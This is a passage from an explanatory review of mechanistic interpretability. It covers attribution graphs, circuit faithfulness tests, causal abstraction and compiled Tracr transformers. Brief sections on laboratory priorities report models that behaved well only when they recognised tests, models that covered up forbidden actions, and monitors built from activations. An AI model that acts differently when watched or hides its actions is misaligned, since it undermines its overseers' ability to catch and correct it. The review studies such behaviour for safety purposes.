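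The replacement is imperfect, so Lindsey and colleagues correct it separately for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and add error nodes, which hold the difference between its MLP outputs and the transcoder's. They also keep the attention weights constant at their values from that run. The resulting "local replacement model" reproduces the original's activations on that prompt. Nobody can interpret the error nodes, but they show how much of the computation the features don't explain.

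Once the attention weights are held constant, attention only takes weighted averages, and everything between one feature and the next is linear. Each active feature's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, input tokens and error nodes, plus a constant. These contributions are the edges of the attribution graph, and its output nodes are the logits.

The full graph is too large to read, so researchers prune it. They calculate how much each node contributes to the output, directly or through other nodes, and remove those with little influence. Suppose that a feature for producing "Austin" receives 1.2 from "Texas", 0.6 from "say a capital" and 0.2 from "Dallas", or 60, 30 and 10 per cent of its input. If "Dallas" also supplies half the input of "Texas", its total influence is 10 + 0.5 × 60 = 40 per cent, so pruning keeps it even though its direct edge is weak. Lindsey and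 colleagues then label the remaining features by examining texts that activate them, and group similar features by hand into "supernodes".

### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this by finding the state and then its capital, or by using a memorised link between the two cities. Lindsey and colleagues' graph contains both routes. Features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", and features for "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals. This group and the "Texas" features together activate "say Austin". The "Dallas" features also connect directly to "say Austin".

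This account so far describes only the replacement model. To test it on Haiku itself, the researchers took one group of features at a time and set those features to a negative multiple of their normal values. They had chosen the labels and groups before running these tests.

| Group inhibited | Effect on other features | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" | "Texas" and "say Austin" weaken, "say a capital" barely changes | Other state capitals |
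| "capital" | "say a capital" and "say Austin" weaken, "Texas" barely changes | – |
| "say a capital" | – | Words that are not capitals |

They also traced the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a matching graph with "California" in the middle. When they suppressed the "Texas" features on the original prompt and activated the "California" ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". The prompt still contained "Dallas", so changing the middle step was enough to override the shortcut. However, the researchers chose how strongly to activate the new features, so the swap does not measure how much each route normally contributes. Replacements that were not US states sometimes had to be activated more strongly.

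Lindsey and colleagues put most weight on how the interventions change the model's answer, because the effects on other features are weaker evidence. The researchers hold activations up to a chosen layer at the altered values, which guarantees that features before that layer respond as the graph's direct edges predict. Beyond that layer, the model may behave differently because the graph has missed another mechanism or because a chain of steps in the replacement model does not exist in the original.

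In another of their graphs, Haiku followed a line ending in "grab it" with one ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, though the researchers had expected Haiku to choose the rhyme only on reaching the last word. Suppressing these features and adding one for "green" changed the probable last word, but only when done at the line break. The researchers found such planning features in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, either the transcoder had no feature for the planned word or Haiku had not planned.

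These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even those explanations cover only a small fraction of the mechanism. The examples show that Haiku can use an intermediate step or plan a rhyme, but not how often it does either.

### Explaining where a head attends

Fixing the attention weights makes the graph linear but leaves out why a head attended to a particular position. In the "Aunt Sally" example, that reason is most of the explanation. A graph could show information about "Sally" passing through the induction head to the output without showing that the head attended there because the token before "Sally" was "Aunt".

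Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extend attribution graphs to cover this. Queries and keys are both linear in the residual stream. If the features at the query's position have strengths zᵢ and those at the key's position have strengths yⱼ, the head's attention score is, up to a constant factor and leaving out errors,

Σ Σ zᵢ yⱼ (Q dᵢ) · (K dⱼ), summed over all pairs i, j,

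where Q and K are the head's query and key matrices. Each term shows how much a pair of features raised or lowered the attention. In the induction head, a large term should pair "this token is 'Aunt'" at the last position with "the token before was 'Aunt'" at "Sally". The number of terms grows quickly, though. With 160 active features at each position, one head has 25,600 pairs for every pair of positions.

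A preliminary study in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) used this method to examine a failure in Haiku. The model answered all 129 two-option questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent when the prompt also stated a harmful purpose. The researchers found that features for refusal at the query's position combined with features for harm at the key's position to lower attention to the correct option. Suppressing one refusal feature raised accuracy to 93 per cent. The 48.1 per cent score is close to chance, whereas a model that reliably identified the right answer and then gave the other one would score near zero. The low attention to the correct option also fits guessing better, although a mixture of the two behaviours could produce the same average.

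### Open tools and circuits of neurons

Outside researchers could not repeat the experiments on Haiku, whose weights are private. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, a library for building attribution graphs on open models. The library computes the direct effect of every active feature, error node and input token on each later feature and logit, and lets users set features to new values to test the result. According to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts an interactive viewer for the graphs, the library first supported small Gemma and Llama models and later Qwen3-4B. The first release used an ordinary transcoder for each layer instead of a cross-layer one.

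*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a study by the non-profit AI research laboratory Transluce, builds circuits from the MLP's own neurons instead of a replacement model. A neuron has the same form as a transcoder feature, since it reads along one direction, applies a nonlinear function and writes along another. The neurons' outputs add up exactly to the MLP's output, so there is no reconstruction error and nothing extra to train. Besides the circuit for verb agreement, Transluce traced prompts like the one about Dallas and found small groups of neurons that map a city to its state. Steering these neurons changed the capital that the model named. Transluce worked independently of Anthropic and found this intermediate step without a transcoder, so the step is less likely to be an artefact of Anthropic's replacement model, although the two teams studied different language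 models.

A circuit of neurons is readable only if most neurons are unimportant on any one prompt. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises a result from Goodfire, where Cammarata works. Goodfire's researchers removed the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLPs, and the loss rose by 2.9 per cent. As with autoencoders, a small rise in average loss could hide serious damage to rare behaviours. Neuron circuits also do not explain the attention weights, and researchers still have to work out what each neuron responds to.

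### Two laboratories change course

The field originally aimed to turn a network into a description that people could read in full. Attribution graphs came closer to this than earlier methods did. The two companies that had invested heavily in this aim have both moved away from it.

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced its change of approach in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). Arthur Conmy, the first author of the ACDC paper, is a co-author. The team writes that near-complete reverse engineering still seems far out of reach, and that the useful results so far came from very incomplete understanding. They also think they misjudged their progress. For much of 2024 they scored autoencoders on how well a few latents could reconstruct activations, without knowing what a better score would make possible. They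 learned far more from practical tasks such as detecting harmful intent.

The team now ties its research to proxy tasks, which are measurable problems on current models whose solution would help make advanced AI safe. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting with simple methods, such as prompting, probing, steering and reading the model's written reasoning, and using complex ones only if these fail. Its main example, which needed no circuit, concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had shown no misaligned behaviour in some of Anthropic's tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. After Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for test awareness from its activations, it misbehaved in about 8 per cent of cases.

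The DeepMind team does not rule out that the ambitious approach would work with more time and money. The disagreement is partly about how science advances. If major discoveries usually come from curiosity and have unpredictable uses, then requiring research to soon improve performance on a measurable task will exclude some of them. The team allows exploratory projects but wants them to have a time limit and end with a test on a proxy task. Barez and colleagues list pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as two of six orientations in current research, so the older, ambitious aim still has supporters.

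Anthropic followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the team used to aim for a full understanding of networks by breaking them into interpretable parts, and now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, but Lindsey writes more about the need for quicker results. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 solves problems this way much better than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Inspecting activations becomes more urgent if investigators can learn less from a model's output. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators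 want to know what led to those decisions.

For this work, Anthropic increasingly uses tools that translate activations directly into text. These tools are easier to apply than full circuit analysis and already support monitors on Anthropic's deployed models, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

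## Why tests of a claimed circuit disagree

The name circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small kept 87 per cent of the model's logit difference when they ablated every head outside it. That figure depends on both the circuit and how they ran the test. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders retested the same circuit with other reasonable ablations in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), and some scores were above 100 or below 0 per cent.

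### One circuit, many scores

Ablating the edges outside the circuit, instead of whole heads, raised the score substantially. Switching from mean to resample ablation lowered it, as did ablating at every token position instead of only those the circuit specifies. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as particular edges at particular positions, and the tests closest to this description gave a median score well above 100 per cent.

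A circuit's score also depends on whether we average over prompts before or after computing the percentage. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100 per cent. If we compute a percentage for each prompt first, we get 75 and 200, which average 137.5. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the percentages gives much higher scores. A few prompts reached tens of thousands of per cent, which happens when the model's own logit difference is close to zero. The middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, so a circuit can have a good average and still do badly on many prompts.

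Another circuit they tested recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean-ablating the whole model reduces accuracy to about 33 per cent, which is chance. Resampling the whole model's activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport reduces accuracy to 0, because the new activations carry a signal for the wrong sport. Resampling only the activations outside the circuit also gives 0, because they still carry that signal.

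Usually no single ablation method is correct, because each one defines a different task for the circuit. Miller and colleagues show this with a compiled transformer, whose program is known. At each position it outputs the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". One edge, from the input to an attention head, supplies only the positions of the tokens. Positions are the same in every input, so resampling preserves this information and the circuit can leave out the edge, whereas zero ablation removes the information unless the circuit includes the edge. Even when researchers know the program, they have to decide whether working out the positions is part of the task. For the name circuit, the equivalent decision is whether to include the computation that determines that a name should come next.

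### Different data, different circuits

Even with a fixed test, the search can find different circuits, because it also depends on its data and settings. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) patched the edges of GPT-2 small one at a time and measured each edge's effect on each prompt. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. With EAP, which estimates these effects from gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

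They then drew 100 datasets at random, with replacement, from the original prompts and searched for a circuit on each, using EAP-IG. To compare two circuits they used the Jaccard index,

J = (edges in both circuits) / (edges in at least one).

The index averaged 0.561 across three models and three tasks. At that value, two circuits of equal size share about 72 per cent of their edges. The index was 0.790 for fresh prompts from the same generator and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. Circuits varied more in the two Llama models, which have about a billion parameters each, than in GPT-2 small.

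Changing the search settings had a larger effect. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues looked for the circuit that completes a range of years. One version of EAP-IG found 28 edges. Another, which used a different replacement value and a median instead of a sum, found 10. The Jaccard index was 0.086, which means the circuits shared three edges, yet each disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the prompts. On the name task, two settings gave circuits of six and nine edges with only one in common. But both disagreed with the model on 69 per cent of prompts, so neither explains much, and the difference between them is less surprising.

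Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average index over at least 100 resampled datasets is above 0.8. A lower average could mean either that the data are too noisy to identify the best circuit or that several circuits explain the behaviour equally well. More prompts would help only in the first case.

A high overlap score can result from how ties between heads are broken rather than from a shared mechanism. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of short formal proofs. They compared an ordinary network with one in which 75 per cent of the weights were fixed at zero, taking the ten heads with the most connections in each circuit. Many heads were tied, and the software broke ties by the heads' numbering, which favours the same heads in both networks.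 On proofs that both networks got right, this gave a Jaccard index of 0.666. Breaking ties at random lowered the index to 0.028.

Comparing groups of connections instead of heads gave an overlap of 0.163, against 0.155 for random groups. The two networks may solve the task differently, so a low overlap does not discredit the search. High overlaps also need a random baseline. Repeated searches on the same network gave overlaps of 0.78 to 0.80, but random selections of the same size gave 0.75 to 0.77.

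Sheng and Fu support one of their claims with an intervention instead of an overlap score. In the sparse network, they removed the components that appeared in circuits for proofs combining several rules but not in circuits for single rules. Accuracy on the combined proofs fell from at least 97.5 per cent to between 29.5 and 94 per cent, depending on the task, while accuracy on single rules stayed at 99.5 per cent or more.

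Shared benchmarks remove some of researchers' freedom to choose tasks and data. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025) ranks search methods on a fixed set of tasks and datasets, so differences in prompts can't explain the ranking. Seth and colleagues point out that researchers can't extend it to their own data, and a method that ranks first on its tasks may still be unstable on others.

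### Testing what each part does

A faithfulness score measures which components matter, but not what they do. Causal scrubbing, which researchers at Redwood Research proposed in 2022, tests both. The researcher states a hypothesis about what each part of the circuit computes, then replaces each part's activation with one from another input that should give the same value under that hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, the output should not change.

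For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the hypothesis is that the early head records the previous token at the position of "Sally". If so, replacing its output there with its output at the token after "Aunt" in any other prompt should preserve the prediction. If it doesn't, the head must also have been passing on other information. For components outside the circuit, we can use replacement activations from any input.

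A strict version of such a test gives every path through the network its own copy of each activation, so that researchers can replace one path without disturbing others. The number of paths grows exponentially with depth. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can go through one of 12 heads or none, and then through the MLP or past it, which makes 26 options. Over 12 layers that gives about 10¹⁷ paths, before counting token positions. Vague hypotheses also pass easily. The claim that every detail of the input matters to every component allows no replacements, so it cannot fail.

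Causal abstraction makes a more demanding comparison, between the network and a complete high-level program. Setting a variable in the program and making the matching change in the network must lead to the same output. For the name task, a simple program has one intermediate variable, P, which records whether the repeated name came first or second. The program then outputs the name in the other position. Take two prompts:

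- **Base:** "After Mary and John went to the office, John gave a ring to". P is "second" and the answer is "Mary".
- **Source:** "After Ann and Tom went to the office, Ann gave a ring to". P is "first" and the answer is "Tom".

If we run the program on the base prompt but set P to its value from the source prompt, it outputs "John". The network passes if it also outputs "John" after we copy the activation that supposedly holds P from the source run into the base run. "John" is not the right answer to either prompt, so the network would fail if we had only copied over an answer. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of pairs of base and source prompts on which the network and the program agree.

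### Distributed alignment search

The network may store P along a direction that does not line up with any neuron. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the direction. For a direction v of length 1, the swap is

h′ = h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base) v.

The swap gives the base activation the source's value along v and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. Gradient descent adjusts v, with the network's weights frozen, to make the network's outputs after swaps match the program's as often as possible. For a variable that needs several dimensions, DAS learns a rotation of the whole space and swaps a few of the rotated coordinates. Unlike a probe, DAS learns from the effects of its interventions.

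Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, used DAS to look for P in GPT-2 small. A single direction in the residual stream after layer 8 reached an accuracy of 70 per cent. Each head in layer 8 scored 0 on its own, and heads 8.6 and 8.10 together scored below 20 per cent, although Wang and colleagues had identified both as S-inhibition heads. The two results are compatible because Wang and colleagues measured shifts in the logit difference, while interchange accuracy counts only shifts large enough to change the answer.

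### Dormant paths

A successful swap might not show where the network stores a variable. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates the problem with a tiny network that turns an input x into three hidden values, h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The table shows what happens when we patch activations from a run on x = 5 into a run on x = 1.

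| Direction patched | Hidden values after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2, halfway between h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The output ignores h₁, which carries x, and h₂ is always 0 in normal runs. A patch along the direction between h₁ and h₂ picks up the difference in x from h₁ and writes part of it into h₂, which the output does read. This patch works as well as patching h₃, which carries the signal in normal runs, even though it uses a path that is inactive in those runs.

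Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. They trained a DAS direction for P on the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP, which Wang and colleagues had found unimportant. Patching it reduced the logit difference by 46.7 per cent. The MLP's output matrix maps 3,072 hidden activations to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation space have no effect on the output. When they removed the part of the direction that lies in those dimensions, the reduction fell to 13.5 per cent. Patching the whole MLP activation slightly increased the logit difference. Patching a DAS direction in the residual stream reduced the logit difference by 140.7 per cent, enough to reverse the model's preference on average. The reduction was still 127.5 per cent after they removed the part of that direction that has no effect on the name movers' queries.

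Wu and colleagues, who include the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion". They apply the same test to h₃ in the tiny network. Part of h₃ also lies in dimensions that the output ignores, because a change of 1 in h₂ has the same effect on the output as a change of 2 in h₃. Without that part, patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so h₃ fails the test, although it is the one direction that everybody agrees is right. They also note that the MLP direction changed the answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they would count as finding nothing. The logit difference can fall by a large percentage even when little has changed. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same.

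Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components usually share a signal, so three that each remove half of the logit difference would together change the answer. The reply shows that removing the ignored part is not a reliable test in general, but it does not explain away the failure of the whole-MLP patch. If the MLP passed P on in normal runs, replacing all its activations should have moved the answer in the same direction as the DAS patch. Makelov and colleagues also found a more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, which makes it hard to argue that DAS had discovered something the layer learned. Patching the whole component is therefore a useful check on any direction found inside it.

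### Maps that fit any program

DAS looks only for straight directions, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, replaced the rotation with an arbitrary invertible function and proved that almost any network then matches almost any program for its task. The proof assumes that:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can;
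- no layer gives two inputs the same activations;
- at every layer, some activation leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough layers and neurons to fit the program's steps in order;
- the network solves the task.

Because every input produces a distinct activation, a sufficiently flexible function can work like a lookup table. For each combination of inputs used in a swap, it returns an activation that makes the network give the answer the program requires. The researcher then credits the network with a computation that the function performs.

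The experiments also included networks that could not do the task, which the theorem does not cover. Sutter and colleagues used a simplified program for the name task and Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. With an eight-layer network as the map, interchange accuracy on the largest model was nearly perfect throughout training, even when the model's weights were still random, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. With linear maps, interchange accuracy followed the model's real performance much more closely, but it was still sometimes higher.

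The same argument was made earlier about powerful probes, and one remedy from that debate, testing on unseen cases, also helps here. The flexible maps failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. Wu and colleagues had asked for similar testing of DAS a year earlier. They criticised an experiment in which Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, since such a direction may do no more than force one answer. Testing on new names would rule out a lookup table for particular sentences, but Sutter and colleagues say they have no principled way to decide how complex a map may be.

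The usual answer is to restrict the search to linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) observes that nobody has yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable nonlinearly. Linear maps can also handle features that need several dimensions, such as the days of the week arranged in a circle. The restriction is therefore reasonable for now, although most searches have used linear maps and would have missed a nonlinear variable.

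### Several explanations that all pass

Even without flexible maps, more than one explanation can pass every test. This can happen with a small network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of A and B is 1. The network has two neurons, n₁ = ReLU(A + B) and n₂ = ReLU(A + B − 1), and its output, n₁ − 2n₂, counts as on when it is above ½.

| A and B | n₁ | n₂ | Output | n₁ read as "at least one" | n₁ read as "exactly one" |
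|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No | No |
| One is 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Both 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Yes | No |

On the first reading, n₁ detects "at least one", n₂ detects "both", and the output combines them. On the second, n₁ already computes the answer and the output copies it. Both readings fit all four inputs, but we can tell them apart by intervening on n₂. If we run the network on two 1s but set n₂ to 0, the value it has when only one input is 1, the output becomes 2 and switches on. The first reading predicts this, but on the second, changing n₂ should make no difference.

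Interventions do not always identify a single explanation of a network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks with two hidden layers of three neurons each on XOR. The networks were small enough to check every possible circuit. Many different circuits reproduced the network's answers perfectly, and each could be interpreted in several consistent ways. The researchers also took two candidate programs and searched for groups of neurons that matched each program's variables. Both programs reached an interchange accuracy of 100 per cent, each with several different groups of neurons.

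These results show that the usual criteria do not guarantee a unique explanation, but they do not show how often large language models have more than one. Méloux and colleagues discuss whether having several explanations matters. On a pragmatic view, an explanation only has to predict the network's behaviour or let people control it, and two explanations that do this equally well are equally good. XOR has only four inputs, so explanations that predict the correct output for all four can differ only about what happens inside the network. Researchers can test a language model on only a tiny share of the possible prompts, however, and two explanations that agree on every tested prompt may predict different behaviour on the rest.

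## Compiling a program into a transformer, and testing the methods on it

When several explanations of a network pass every test, researchers cannot tell from the tests which one is right. They can avoid this problem by writing the program first and converting it into weights. Tracr, a compiler that Google DeepMind released in 2023, converts programs written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer.

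### Programs made of heads and MLPs

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a programming language for describing what a transformer can compute without writing out its weight matrices. Every variable in a RASP program is a sequence with one value per input token. A function that produces such a sequence is called a sequence operation, or s-op. The two basic s-ops are tokens and indices. For the input "cat", tokens produces [c, a, t] and indices produces [0, 1, 2].

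A program builds new s-ops from old ones in two ways:

- Elementwise operations work on each position separately, as an MLP does. For "cat", indices + 1 is [1, 2, 3].
- Select and aggregate together move information between positions, as an attention head does. Select compares a query value at each position with a key value at every position and marks the pairs that meet a condition. Aggregate then averages a third s-op over the marked positions.

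Two lines are enough to reverse a word:

flip = select(indices, length − indices − 1, ==)

reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)

For "cat", length − indices − 1 is [2, 1, 0], so the first position selects position 2, the second selects position 1 and the third selects position 0, which gives "tac". Computing the length takes another head, which attends equally to all three positions and averages an s-op that is 1 at the first position and 0 elsewhere. The average is 1/3, and an elementwise operation inverts it to get 3.

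RASP also has the limits of a transformer. Information can move between positions only through select and aggregate, and a program cannot repeat a step a number of times that depends on the input. A RASP head is more limited than a real attention head in one respect, because it gives equal weight to every position it selects.

Weiss and colleagues worked out how many layers and heads each program needs, but they trained ordinary transformers of those sizes rather than deriving the weights. On reversal, two-layer networks reached an average accuracy of 99.9 per cent, compared with 23.1 per cent for one-layer networks. In a trained two-layer network, the second head attended exactly as flip does. The first head favoured the last position instead of attending equally to all positions, so it had apparently learned another way to find the length. Training may therefore find a different solution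 from the one in the RASP program.

### Six steps from program to weights

The main example in *Tracr* computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x":

is_x = (tokens == "x")

prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)

frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)

The second line makes each position select itself and everything before it. Tracr converts the program into weights in six steps:

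1. Trace the program as a graph that runs from tokens and indices to the output. Here is_x depends on tokens, and frac_prevs depends on indices and is_x.
2. List the values that each variable can take. The list is finite because the user fixes the vocabulary and the maximum length in advance. With at most three tokens, for example, frac_prevs can be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1.
3. Translate each operation separately. Elementwise operations become MLPs, and each pair of select and aggregate becomes a head.
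4. Assign these pieces to layers, so that each comes after the pieces it depends on. Tracr uses rules of thumb for this, which give a correct model but not always the smallest one.
5. Build the residual stream by giving every variable its own subspace, at right angles to all the others, and reserving it for that variable from the first layer to the last.
6. Write out the weight matrices, splitting each head's operations into query, key, value and output matrices.

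Tracr gives a categorical variable one dimension for each possible value, with a 1 in the dimension for the current value and 0 in the others (a one-hot encoding). It gives a numerical variable a single dimension that holds the number. Until the last step, Tracr works in an intermediate language called Craft, in which dimensions have names such as "tokens:x", so researchers can look up what every dimension of the finished model holds. Because each variable has its own subspace, the model has no superposition.

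The compiled model is a standard transformer without the usual rescaling of the residual stream. In this example, its heads can also attend to later positions, so the program has to exclude those positions itself.

### The fraction of "x" so far

For a vocabulary of a, b, c and x, the compiled model has a residual stream of 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, including a dimension for each token, a dimension for each position and one that is always 1. The other two hold is_x and frac_prevs, and start at zero. The model has two layers, but only the first layer's MLP and the second layer's attention head do anything. Every layer must have both attention and an MLP, so Tracr adds inactive attention to the first layer and an inactive MLP to the second.

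The table follows the input "x a c x" through the dimensions that matter most.

| Dimension | Written by | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tokens:x | Embedding | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| tokens:a | Embedding | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| tokens:c | Embedding | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| is_x | First-layer MLP | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| frac_prevs | Second-layer head | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The MLP copies the value of tokens:x into is_x. The head then averages is_x over the current and earlier positions. At "c", for instance, it averages 1, 0 and 0 to get 1/3.

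A softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so Tracr has to approximate RASP's all-or-nothing selection. It gives a selected position a score of 1 and an unselected one a score of 0, then multiplies every score by 100. It also puts an extra token at the start of every input, with a score of ½ before the multiplication, so that a head with nothing to select attends to that token. At "a", the first "x" and "a" itself score 100, the start token scores 50, and the two later tokens score 0. After the softmax, "x" and "a" each have a weight of almost exactly ½, and the start token's weight is about 10⁻²².

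### What probes and patches must find

We know every weight in this model, so we can derive the results that probing and patching must give on it. The results below come from that derivation, not from a published experiment. *Tracr* suggests testing probes on compiled models as future work, but we searched the literature and found no published study that does so.

A linear probe for "is this token x?" scores 100 per cent on the embedding, because tokens:x already holds the answer, and at every later stage, because nothing overwrites tokens:x. A plot of accuracy against depth would be flat and would not show that the first MLP writes is_x. Researchers who looked for the earliest layer with high accuracy would conclude that the embedding computes is_x.

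Selectivity would not help. It is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on Hewitt and Liang's control task, which gives each word a random label. Every token in this model has its own dimension, so a linear probe can learn any labelling of the four tokens perfectly. A probe for whether a token is x therefore has a selectivity of 100 − 100 = 0, even though this is the only fact about the tokens that the program uses.

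A sparse autoencoder would probably fail to separate tokens:x from is_x. The two are always active together after the first MLP, so the sparsity penalty favours a single latent for both, as it did for formal French text. They are separate variables in the program, but no method that uses only activations from that stage can distinguish them.

A probe can detect a property that the program ignores. It can tell "a" from "b" at the last layer with perfect accuracy, because tokens:a and tokens:b are still in the stream, even though no component treats the two differently. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes compiled models as minimal, with only the components that the program needs, but even a minimal model can carry information that it never uses.

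Patching gives the right answer about both properties. The next table shows the results when we run the model on "x a c x" and replace activations at the second position with those from another input.

| Source of the patch | What we replace, and when | Output |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | – | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |
| "x b c x" | Whole stream, after the first MLP | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |
| "x x c x" | Whole stream, after the first MLP | 1, 1, 2/3, 3/4 |
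| "x x c x" | Only the token dimensions, after the first MLP | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |
| "x x c x" | Only is_x, after the first MLP | 1, 1, 2/3, 3/4 |
| "x x c x" | Whole stream, after the second-layer head | 1, 1, 1/3, 1/2 |

Swapping "a" for "b" has no effect. Swapping "a" for "x" changes the fraction at that position and every later one, but only if the patch includes is_x. Changing tokens:x has no effect at this stage because the first MLP has already used it, though changing it before that MLP would have changed the output. In the last row, the patch is applied after the head has moved information between positions, so a patch at the second position no longer affects the third and fourth.

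Training a probe on the embeddings and then erasing its direction after the first MLP could therefore mislead a researcher. If the probe relied only on tokens:x, the erasure would leave is_x intact and the model would work as before. The researcher could correctly conclude that the model does not need the erased direction at that point, but not that it does not use the property.

Probes do better at locating the calculation of the final answer, frac_prevs. Suppose that each token is drawn at random, independently of the others. The fraction at the n-th token is the average of n independent values, and before the head runs, the stream at that position contains only one of them. If the variance of a single value is σ², the fraction has variance σ²/n, of which the current token accounts for σ²/n². A probe trained on that position alone can therefore reach

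R² = (σ²/n²) / (σ²/n) = 1/n.

Before the attention head, the probe predicts the answer perfectly at the first token, explains half the variance at the second and a quarter at the fourth. After the head, R² is 1 at every token. The jump correctly identifies the layer that computes the fraction, but the probe already gets a respectable 0.25 at the fourth token before the model has begun to combine the tokens.

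A circuit search should find a path from the embedding through the first MLP to the head and the output. The ablation determines whether it should also find the edge that carries positions to the head, as Miller and colleagues showed with this same program.

### GPT-2 with a program's variables inside it

The closest published work to a probe test is *Tracr-Injection* (Vergara-Browne and Soto, 2025), which compiles three programs and fine-tunes GPT-2-large to carry their variables in a decodable form. The programs add whole numbers, count the letter "x" and check whether brackets balance. The bracket program checks each type of bracket separately, so it accepts "[(])".

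During fine-tuning, a linear map converted GPT-2's residual stream into a vector with as many dimensions as the compiled model's. At each layer, the loss penalised any difference in direction between the two vectors. It also penalised wrong answers and changes in how GPT-2 predicted ordinary text. Vergara-Browne and Soto also swapped between examples the part of the stream that the map discards, so that GPT-2 had to rely on the rest.

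After training, the map could read the programs' variables from GPT-2's activations. Adding noise to the directions the map reads damaged the answers much more than adding noise to random directions, which is evidence that GPT-2 uses those directions. But this does not test whether an independent probe would find the right variables, because training optimised GPT-2 and the map together.

GPT-2 also did not fully learn the programs. The table compares it with a version that Vergara-Browne and Soto fine-tuned on the same tasks without the compiled variables.

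| Test | With the program's variables (%) | Ordinary fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brackets, like the training data | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Brackets, three times as long | 98.5 | 88.6 |
| Counting, like the training data | 99.2 | 99.8 |
| Counting, three times as long | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Addition, like the training data | 95.0 | 99.7 |
| Addition, four-digit numbers | 0.9 | 6.6 |

The variables helped with brackets, but counting and addition failed on unfamiliar inputs. Vergara-Browne and Soto infer that GPT-2 does not represent the same variables on inputs very different from its training data. Researchers who used the model as an answer key would have to use inputs similar to that data.

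### Compressing a compiled model

A model that reserves separate dimensions for every variable is wasteful and unlike a trained one. Tracr's developers therefore tried to squeeze compiled models into fewer dimensions, which forces superposition on them. They kept all the compiled weights fixed and trained a single matrix W. Components write to a stream s of d dimensions, where d is smaller than the original D:

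what a component reads = W s

what it adds to the stream = Wᵀ × (its original output).

They trained W to minimise the error in the final output plus the squared difference between the two models' activations at every layer. The second term was meant to keep the compressed model running the same program.

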